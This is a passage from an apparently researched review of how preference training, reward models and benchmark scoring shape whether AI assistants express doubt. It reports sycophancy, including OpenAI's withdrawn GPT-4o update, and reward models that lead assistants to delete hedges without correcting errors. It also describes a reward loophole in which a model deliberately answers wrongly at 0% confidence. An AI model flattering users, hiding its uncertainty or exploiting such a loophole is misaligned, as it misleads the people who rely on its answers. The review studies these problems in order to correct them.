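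This result is compatible with the others because the studies used different baselines. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as was the version without special instructions in the Duke study, and neither study found that users preferred something more flattering. Cheng and colleagues instead compared a flattering AI with one that was much more critical than usual. Users seem to rate an assistant lower when it agrees with them less than they expect, but not much higher when it agrees more. If the same is true of confidence, they may give lower ratings to an assistant that hedges more than they are used to, even when its hedges are justified, though this still needs a direct test.

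### The case for ratings

Ratings can reflect how long a task takes, which a count of correct answers leaves out. In another experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people compared SUVs using either AI search or an ordinary search engine. The researchers did not vary how the AI communicated uncertainty. AI search cut the average time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and users rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for ordinary search. Accuracy was similar on four routine comparisons. On a fifth, which the researchers picked because the AI tended to get it wrong, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

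Whether AI search deserved its higher rating depends on how common hard questions are and how serious a mistake would be. If one comparison in 20 is hard, AI search saves 1.8 minutes per comparison but raises the chance of a wrong choice by 2.3 percentage points. It is then worth using if a mistake would be less bad for the user than losing about 78 minutes, which is true of many everyday questions but not of buying a car. The participants couldn't make this calculation, though. They rated the two tools as equally reliable, so they evidently hadn't noticed how often the AI misled them.

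A warning also has no value if people ignore it or turn it off. Suppose Assistant E from the earlier example can display its confidence in two ways. The first saves 40 points per 100 questions for people who use it, but half switch it off. The second saves 28 points, and 90% keep it on. Averaged across all users, the second saves about 25 points and the first saves 20, so the display that looks worse in a decision experiment does more good in practice. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may help predict whether people will give an AI any attention.

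Users who stop using an AI system aren't always worse off. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges made people less willing to use the AI, but people without AI did at least as well. People's stated intentions are also weaker evidence than their choices. Cheng and colleagues asked only about intentions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that their choice of chatbot might determine which one they got later. Once a product is in use, a developer can record how many people keep the uncertainty display switched on.

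Ratings may be the best measure when someone wants comfort or company more than help with a decision. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then asked which they would most like to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Being easy to talk to is a benefit that participants could judge for themselves.

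Users could not judge the longer-term effects of a sycophantic AI in one sitting. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an AI. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic AI reported feeling more understood than users of the neutral one. But they felt no better understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

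### When a rating can track value

People can rate the value of advice only if they learn its results. This is why ratings in the *RLHS* shopping experiment changed once participants learned the consequences of their purchases. Research on human advisers suggests the same, since people prefer overconfident advisers mainly when they lack feedback on accuracy.

Feedback on a few answers isn't enough for users to recognise which style helps them most. The fact-checkers in the study by Sabouri and colleagues learned the truth after every claim and still didn't favour the styles that helped them most. Over five claims, a gain of 22 percentage points means about one more correct verdict, and a gain of 10 means about half of one. No participant could reliably notice such a small difference. If one style led to correct verdicts on 72% of claims and another on 61%, a single user would need nearly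 300 claims in each style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An evaluator can overcome this problem by averaging the ratings of many users, as long as each of them knows how their own decisions turned out.

Even then, rating one answer at a time can undervalue a justified hedge. When users lose 6 points for each check and 20 for each wrong answer they accept, users of Assistant E should check every answer marked 50%, but 65% of those checks will find nothing wrong. A user who rates each hedge by whether it caught an error will rate most of them a waste of time. It would be fairer to show users their total after 100 questions, which would be a loss of 360 points if they had checked the doubtful answers and 400 if they had accepted everything.

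Raters should be people who bear the consequences of acting on the answer. An annotator paid by the hour can judge whether an answer about a battery is clear, but won't be left with a battery that doesn't fit if the answer is wrong.

An evaluator who can't measure outcomes every time could run one decision experiment, check whether ratings rank the displays in the same order as the outcomes do, and then use ratings for similar tasks. This shortcut depends on the tasks being very similar. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, average accuracy was highest with the probability display on visual puzzles but lowest with it on law school questions. Ratings for understanding changed in the same way, but an evaluator who relied on the puzzle results would have chosen the wrong display for the law school questions.

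## How preference data affect a model's expression of doubt

Developers use annotators' ratings to train assistants as well as to evaluate them, so annotators' reactions to hedges can change how often the next model hedges. Even a slight average dislike of hedging can have a large effect, because training turns it into a penalty on every hedged answer.

### From ratings to a penalty

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, have it write responses to prompts, rate those responses with one or more reward signals, and update the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. A common signal is a reward model's score.

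Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

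Suppose annotators compare many pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, and choose the plain version 54% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the plain version higher by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. Because the model gives each answer a single score, adding a hedge lowers the score by 0.16 every time, even though annotators chose the hedged version in 46% of the comparisons.

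If the assistant were trained only to raise its score, it would stop hedging. Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a plain answer by e^(0.16/β). An assistant that originally hedged half of its answers would hedge 17% of them if β is 0.1, and 4% if β is 0.05. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same trade-off.

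Annotators probably care much more about correctness than about hedges. If they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, the score difference is 1.39, nearly nine times the penalty for a hedge. But an assistant can always leave out a hedge, even in the many cases where it can't produce a correct answer.

### Hedges in older preference data

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues looked for a penalty against hedging in four preference datasets and in a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on them. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When annotators compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often.

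Annotators didn't favour emphatic confidence either. They preferred plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9%. This preference may still affect users much as a preference for emphatic answers would, since users rely on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones.

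The reward model's scores differed far more than the annotators' choices. Zhou and colleagues had it score responses to questions about capital cities, varying how the responses opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 difference between plain and hedged openings implies that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. A 9% difference in the datasets, if it means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18.

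This comparison probably overstates how much the reward model exaggerated. The responses were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no city named, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score fragments erratically. In a later test with complete wrong answers, the same reward model scored the plain version higher than the hedged one 61–73% of the time, depending on the questions, which is still a clear penalty for hedging but far below 99.7%.

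Reward models can also exaggerate other features of their training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average across five features, the presence of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon.

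The reward models also favoured vague answers much more than people did. Unlike a hedge, a vague claim such as "Exercise supports health and well-being" expresses no doubt, but it is so general that it can hardly be wrong. A reward model that penalises hedges and favours vagueness could therefore teach an assistant to avoid mistakes by saying less, without telling users that it is unsure.

### Newer reward models

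In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five reward models: the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones that were among the best available. They introduced the same answer with either "The answer is…" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", using four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a plain wrong answer.

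The models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, except that a model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured the hedged version on one of the four sets. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, the models picked the correct answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher than plain one: original | After correction | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged: original | After correction |
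|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8 billion) | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

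The ranges in the table cover the four sets of questions. A negative loss means accuracy rose. The oldest model had the smallest penalty, so better reward models haven't solved the problem.

The correction changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes for each answer and converts into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations separately for hedged and plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's activations before the model computed the score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

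Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the general knowledge questions where it could pick out the correct answer and 98.6% of those where it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 65% and 34%. The model's activations had already distinguished the two kinds of question, but the penalty for hedging was so large that this made almost no difference to the ranking.

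A similar correction for explicit labels ("confidence: low", "medium" or "high") was less reliable. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the component that the correction removed seems to have contained information about correctness. Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much more often such an assistant would hedge.

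### From reward models to assistants

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained assistants in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first added a confidence score out of 10 to each answer from a standard test set. The reward models consistently rated answers with a confidence of 7 to 10 higher than the same answers with 0 to 3, including answers that annotators had rejected.

Leng and colleagues then trained small models with reinforcement learning on 20,480 prompts. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the original reward model scored the responses. Another version used the same prompts but a corrected reward model, which they had fine-tuned to favour high confidence on answers that annotators had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on two sets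 of questions. Lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Training | ECE, common sense | Area, common sense | ECE, science | Area, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary prompts, original reward model | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| Confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.096 | 0.505 |
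| Confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.027 | 0.612 |

The last two rows are the most informative because only the reward model differs between them. When the original reward model scored the stated confidence, that confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The corrected reward model restored much of the discrimination, roughly halved the calibration error on common-sense questions, and lowered it on the other four sets of questions.

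Ordinary preference training was less harmful than Leng and colleagues suggest by writing that it worsened calibration. When this Llama model answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of the six sets after the training. Its accuracy rose on those four sets, for example from 72% to 76% on common-sense questions. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by getting more answers right, even if it never expresses more doubt.

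### A deployed case

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after release because the updated model was sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also relied on misleading ratings when it decided to release the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the users' positive response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term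 satisfaction.

The case shows how ratings can mislead both training and evaluation, but OpenAI's account concerns agreement and flattery, not stated confidence. It also can't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI thought each might have contributed.

Other evidence suggests that preference data favour agreement with the user only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often appropriate, for instance when the user had made a correct factual claim.

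The datasets differed in cases where agreement was inappropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Who the raters are and what they are asked to judge may therefore affect how a reward model scores agreement as much as any general human liking for agreement does, and the same could be true of how it scores hedges.

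### Do raters really dislike hedges?

An assistant can learn to sound certain before anyone rates its answers. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of confidence and found that they varied widely between kinds of text. The expression "100", for example, was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty. In three of four datasets of example answers used for fine-tuning, emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges, although many phrases were ambiguous.

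Comparisons of models before and after preference training only partly separate these causes. Zhou and colleagues found that early GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before preference training, and less often afterwards. But the released versions may have differed in other ways. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which preference training worsened the calibration of models' internal probabilities but improved that of their stated percentages.

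The experiment by Leng and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it changed only the reward model. Yet it doesn't show that annotators caused the reward model's bias. Annotators had rarely, if ever, compared answers that included confidence scores, since preference datasets generally don't contain such scores. The reward model may have learned to penalize hedges and extended that penalty to low confidence scores, or it may have learned from ordinary text that high scores are good.

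Annotators may also have had good reasons to reject hedged answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of 2023 models, confident answers were correct more often than hedged ones (53% compared with 32%). Suppose an annotator sees one answer of each kind, exactly one is correct, and the models' errors are independent. The confident answer would be the correct one about 71% of the time. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often than the annotators in the four datasets did. (The accuracy figures come from exam questions, so they may not apply to those datasets.)

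Training on preference data can give an assistant a harmful incentive to hide doubt, even when annotators choose sensibly and don't dislike honest doubt. Hedged answers in the data tend to contain more errors, so a reward model that can't identify the errors may penalise the hedges instead. The assistant can then raise its score by deleting "I'm not sure" without correcting the mistake.

Some hedges deserve a penalty, such as an "I think" at the start of every answer. The reward should distinguish these from hedges that mark doubtful answers, which a uniform penalty can't do.

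### Auditing a preference dataset

To find out whether annotators dislike hedges or errors, a developer can ask them to compare versions of the same answer with and without a hedge. The answers should come from the preference dataset and respond to questions with known solutions, so that the developer can analyse correct and wrong answers separately.

Adding a hedge by hand is easy for short answers. A language model can rewrite longer ones, but it may also change other things. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by having the model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature being studied and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effects of rewriting should appear in both. The developer should also include a third version with a neutral phrase of the same length as the hedge, since annotators may simply prefer shorter answers.

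Annotators should see the versions in random order and have enough time to read them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that a forced choice can hide uncertainty. It recommends offering an "unsure" option without penalising those who use it, and reviewing unusually fast ratings. Telling half of the annotators which answers are correct would also help. If only those annotators prefer hedges on wrong answers, the others probably failed to notice the errors, and better fact-checking may help more than new instructions about tone.

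Small audits can miss a preference that matters in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature, which is enough to reveal a strong preference. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 54–46 split at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,200 independent comparisons, and another 1,200 for the other group of answers.

The results imply that training would reward a hedge when the assistant's probability of being correct, p, is below b/(a + b). Here a is the score advantage of the plain version when the answer is correct, and b is the score advantage of the hedged version when the answer is wrong. Below that threshold, the expected gain from hedging, (1 − p) × b, is greater than the expected loss, p × a.

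Suppose annotators choose the plain version of correct answers 70% of the time and the hedged version of wrong answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain version gets 0.85 more reward when the answer is correct, and the hedged version gets 0.41 more when it is wrong. Hedging therefore raises the expected reward only when the assistant is less than about 32% likely to be correct. A user who loses 6 points for a check and 20 for an unchecked error should check any answer that is less than 70% likely to be correct. Training on these choices would remove many hedges that this user needs, even though the annotators prefer hedges on wrong answers. If they preferred plain versions of wrong answers too, hedging would never raise the expected reward.

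The developer should then run the reward model on the same pairs. If its score differences match the annotators' choices, the problem is in the ratings. If the differences are much larger than those choices imply, the reward model has exaggerated a weak preference or learned one from elsewhere.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing preference data according to whether agreement is appropriate. Developers could do the same for hedges by adding pairs in which the hedged version of a wrong answer is preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues used extra pairs to correct for other features, which reduced disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. For hedges, the extra pairs must also include correct answers whose plain version is preferred, or the reward model may learn to favour hedging everywhere.

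Finally, the developer can train one copy of the assistant on the original preference data and another on the balanced data, then compare how often each hedges its correct and wrong answers. This would test every step from annotators' choices to the assistant's wording, whereas Leng and colleagues tested only the steps after the reward model.

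## Scoring and training models on the payoffs of decisions

A developer can reward a model according to what a user would gain or lose from its answers, rather than whether annotators prefer them. The simplest place to start is benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)k points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

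| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only above | Average score for answering at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

This is the cost-loss rule in another form, if we assume that a user who gets no answer looks up the answer themselves. A penalty of 9 suits a user for whom an error is ten times as bad as a check. For the user in earlier examples who loses 20 from an error and 6 from a check, the right penalty is about 2.3.

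Scoring by accuracy alone sets k to zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods partly because developers optimise them for tests scored this way. The paper reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which grades chat replies on a ten-point scale, might still give "I don't know" a lower grade than a fair answer containing false claims.

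*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. O4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

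In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target in each question. For example, a question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and give the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. Stating even an arbitrary target gives every model the same task. Without a stated target, a cautious model and a bold one may each be right for different users, and the benchmark has to favour one of them.

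For the *Nature* paper, the researchers also tested whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to reduce false answers. In February 2026, they put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models. They then added a consistency check, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring.

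| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have left it out. But it also cut wrong answers, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which raised every score that penalised them. When the questions did state the scoring, the check improved scores at every penalty. At zero penalty, where abstaining can't raise the score, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two.

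Although the questions included the scoring rules, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Some developers already report scores that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, whose "net score" gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too low for many medical or legal questions.

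The *Nature* paper acknowledges that stating the target has a drawback, because users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be. A model could follow every stated target and still misjudge the stakes when someone asks only whether two drugs are safe together. A thorough benchmark would therefore include some questions where the model has to infer the stakes from context.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

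To score well under penalties, a model has to estimate how likely it is to be right and abstain when that estimate is too low. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the second step in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). Each prompt gave the scoring rule, with a penalty of up to 100 points, and asked the model to answer with a confidence level or abstain. The prompt didn't state the confidence threshold implied by the penalty.

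The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But the models also kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues measure the cost of these choices as regret, the expected points a model gives up by its own estimate. If c is its stated confidence and it makes the wrong choice given c, then

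regret = (1 + k) × |c − k/(1 + k)|

Regret is zero when a model chooses the option, answering or abstaining, with the higher expected score given its confidence. If a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty k for a wrong one is 9, a model that answers at 70% confidence has an expected score of −2, while abstaining would score 0. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.9, so the model's regret is 10 × |0.7 − 0.9|, or 2. Dividing by 1 + k gives a normalised regret of 0.2, which is the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold.

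The next table covers Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers also divided the scores by 1 + k, so a model that always abstained would score 0 and one that was always wrong would score close to −1. The last column shows what each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit its confidence | Normalised regret | Score | Score with threshold applied |
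|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | 0.135 | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | 0.097 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
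| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 37% | 0.069 | −0.86 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Regret by itself is misleading because it assumes the model's stated confidence is accurate. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models but one of the worse scores. Its stated confidence averaged 94%, so by its own estimate answering was nearly always close to the right choice, but most of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 nano had the highest regret because it expressed much more doubt but didn't act on it.

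Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam support only the second part of this conclusion. The models' expected calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and even with the threshold applied, none beat a model that always abstained (GPT-5 nano scored just below zero). The conclusion fits the GPQA Diamond results better. Calibration error was below 0.1 for four of the ten models, and applying the threshold raised normalised scores, averaged over all penalties, by 0.02 to 0.16.

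The four models in the *Nature* study were more flexible, generally abstaining more often as the stated threshold rose. That study used more capable models, asked them for facts rather than solutions to hard problems, and described the scoring as partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty. A small test in the study suggested that this last difference didn't matter much. In both studies, though, the models answered far too often when the penalty was high. A developer with reasonably calibrated confidence estimates can avoid this problem by applying the threshold in ordinary software.

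### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tried to improve a model's decisions by changing only the prompt. They ask the model for its confidence, tell it the payoffs, and give it five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, or p is above 70%.

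To check whether models abstained on the right questions, the researchers asked again after each abstention and required a best guess. They measured abstention quality as the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of correct answers it withheld. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, and one that withholds all its wrong answers and no correct ones scores 1.

In tests of three models on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, abstention quality was on average 28.7% higher with I-CALM than with the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini, however, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better than I-CALM. The last column of this table applies the announced payoffs to GPT-5 mini's results.

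| Method (GPT-5 mini) | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Abstention quality | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Ranking by stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Zong and colleagues criticise the "I don't know" prompt for making models abstain too much, and GPT-5 mini did withhold more than half of its correct answers under it. Yet under the payoffs stated in I-CALM, the "I don't know" prompt was the best of the four methods and the only one that scored above 0.40, which a model would earn by abstaining on every question. If abstaining earned nothing, ranking by confidence would come first with 0.20, and the "I don't know" prompt and I-CALM would tie at 0.16. Abstention quality measures how well a method separates right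 answers from wrong ones, but the best number of questions to answer depends on the payoffs.

The prompt that merely allowed models to say "I don't know" also had unpredictable effects. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and a small Llama 3 model answered 0.2%.

### Rewarding text that leads to good forecasts

When a model abstains, users have nothing to base a decision on, whereas a probability lets each user apply their own threshold. Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, to include probabilities in long answers.

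In the first stage, they had the model write eight paragraphs for each request. A larger model, Claude 2, merged these into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. For example, if most paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express high confidence in that name. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write such summaries directly.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a reader function turned it into probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For example, when asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel, the trained model gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. *Treasure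 Island* is correct, so if the reader accepted those figures, the reward would be ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. A paragraph that named *Treasure Island* with certainty would have received 0 if right and about −9.2, the minimum allowed, if wrong.

They compared the result with a version of Llama 2 that they trained to be factually accurate, with no reward for expressing doubt. The table gives the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was correct (for biographies, the share of correct claims) and the expected calibration error of the reader's forecasts.

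| Test | Accuracy, factual training | Accuracy, both stages | Calibration error, factual training | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
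| Biographies, simulated reader | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Most of the improvement over factual training came from the first stage, which taught the model to express doubt at all. The scoring-rule reward added a smaller but consistent improvement, and accuracy didn't fall. Calibration was much worse on biomedical questions than on the trivia used in training, so a developer would need to test each subject separately. The higher accuracy on biographies is partly an artefact, since Band and colleagues attribute such gains to vaguer claims that still counted as correct.

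These experiments mostly used simulated readers, because collecting human forecasts during training would have been too slow. The researchers used Claude 2 to simulate a reader, then trained smaller models to imitate its forecasts. They told both simulated and human readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

The human test only partly supports this substitution. Of 117 people who took the first screening test, 32 passed, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second. They later dropped five of those 15, along with all their ratings, because the five no longer agreed well with Claude. Even after this selection, the correlation between human and simulated readings of the final model's confidence was only 0.63. In a small sample, human readers agreed with each other more closely (0.89). The experiment also measured forecasts, not decisions, so it doesn't show how much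 users would have gained by acting on the forecasts.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward for correctness

For short answers, a model can state its own confidence, and a developer can base the reward directly on that confidence without involving a reader. The Brier score alone isn't an adequate reward, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

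Adding a point for a correct answer removes that loophole. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the stated confidence:

reward = y − (p − y)²

If the answer has probability q of being correct, stating a confidence of q maximizes the expected reward, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q², which is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

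Maximising this reward also minimises the sum of the error rate and the Brier score. It therefore minimises the average total expense of users whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread.

Small changes to the reward can bring the loophole back. If the Brier term counts double, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence gets 0. If a log score replaces the Brier score, the deliberate error has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Band and colleagues could use a log score safely because their reader spreads probability over all the possible answers, so a model gains nothing by naming a wrong one.

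The derivation describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. It also requires questions with known answers, but many users ask for advice that nobody can mark right or wrong. The corrected reward model of Leng and colleagues is the closest test among the studies described earlier, but it used preference data instead of a scoring rule.

### How payoff scores can go wrong

A high penalty for wrong answers can favour a model that rarely answers. A benchmark that used only k = 9 would have ranked a program that always abstains above all four models in the *Nature* study. Reporting scores at several penalties, including zero, exposes such a program because it scores zero at every one. Similarly, a model that hedges every answer in the same words gets no credit under proper scoring rules for distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

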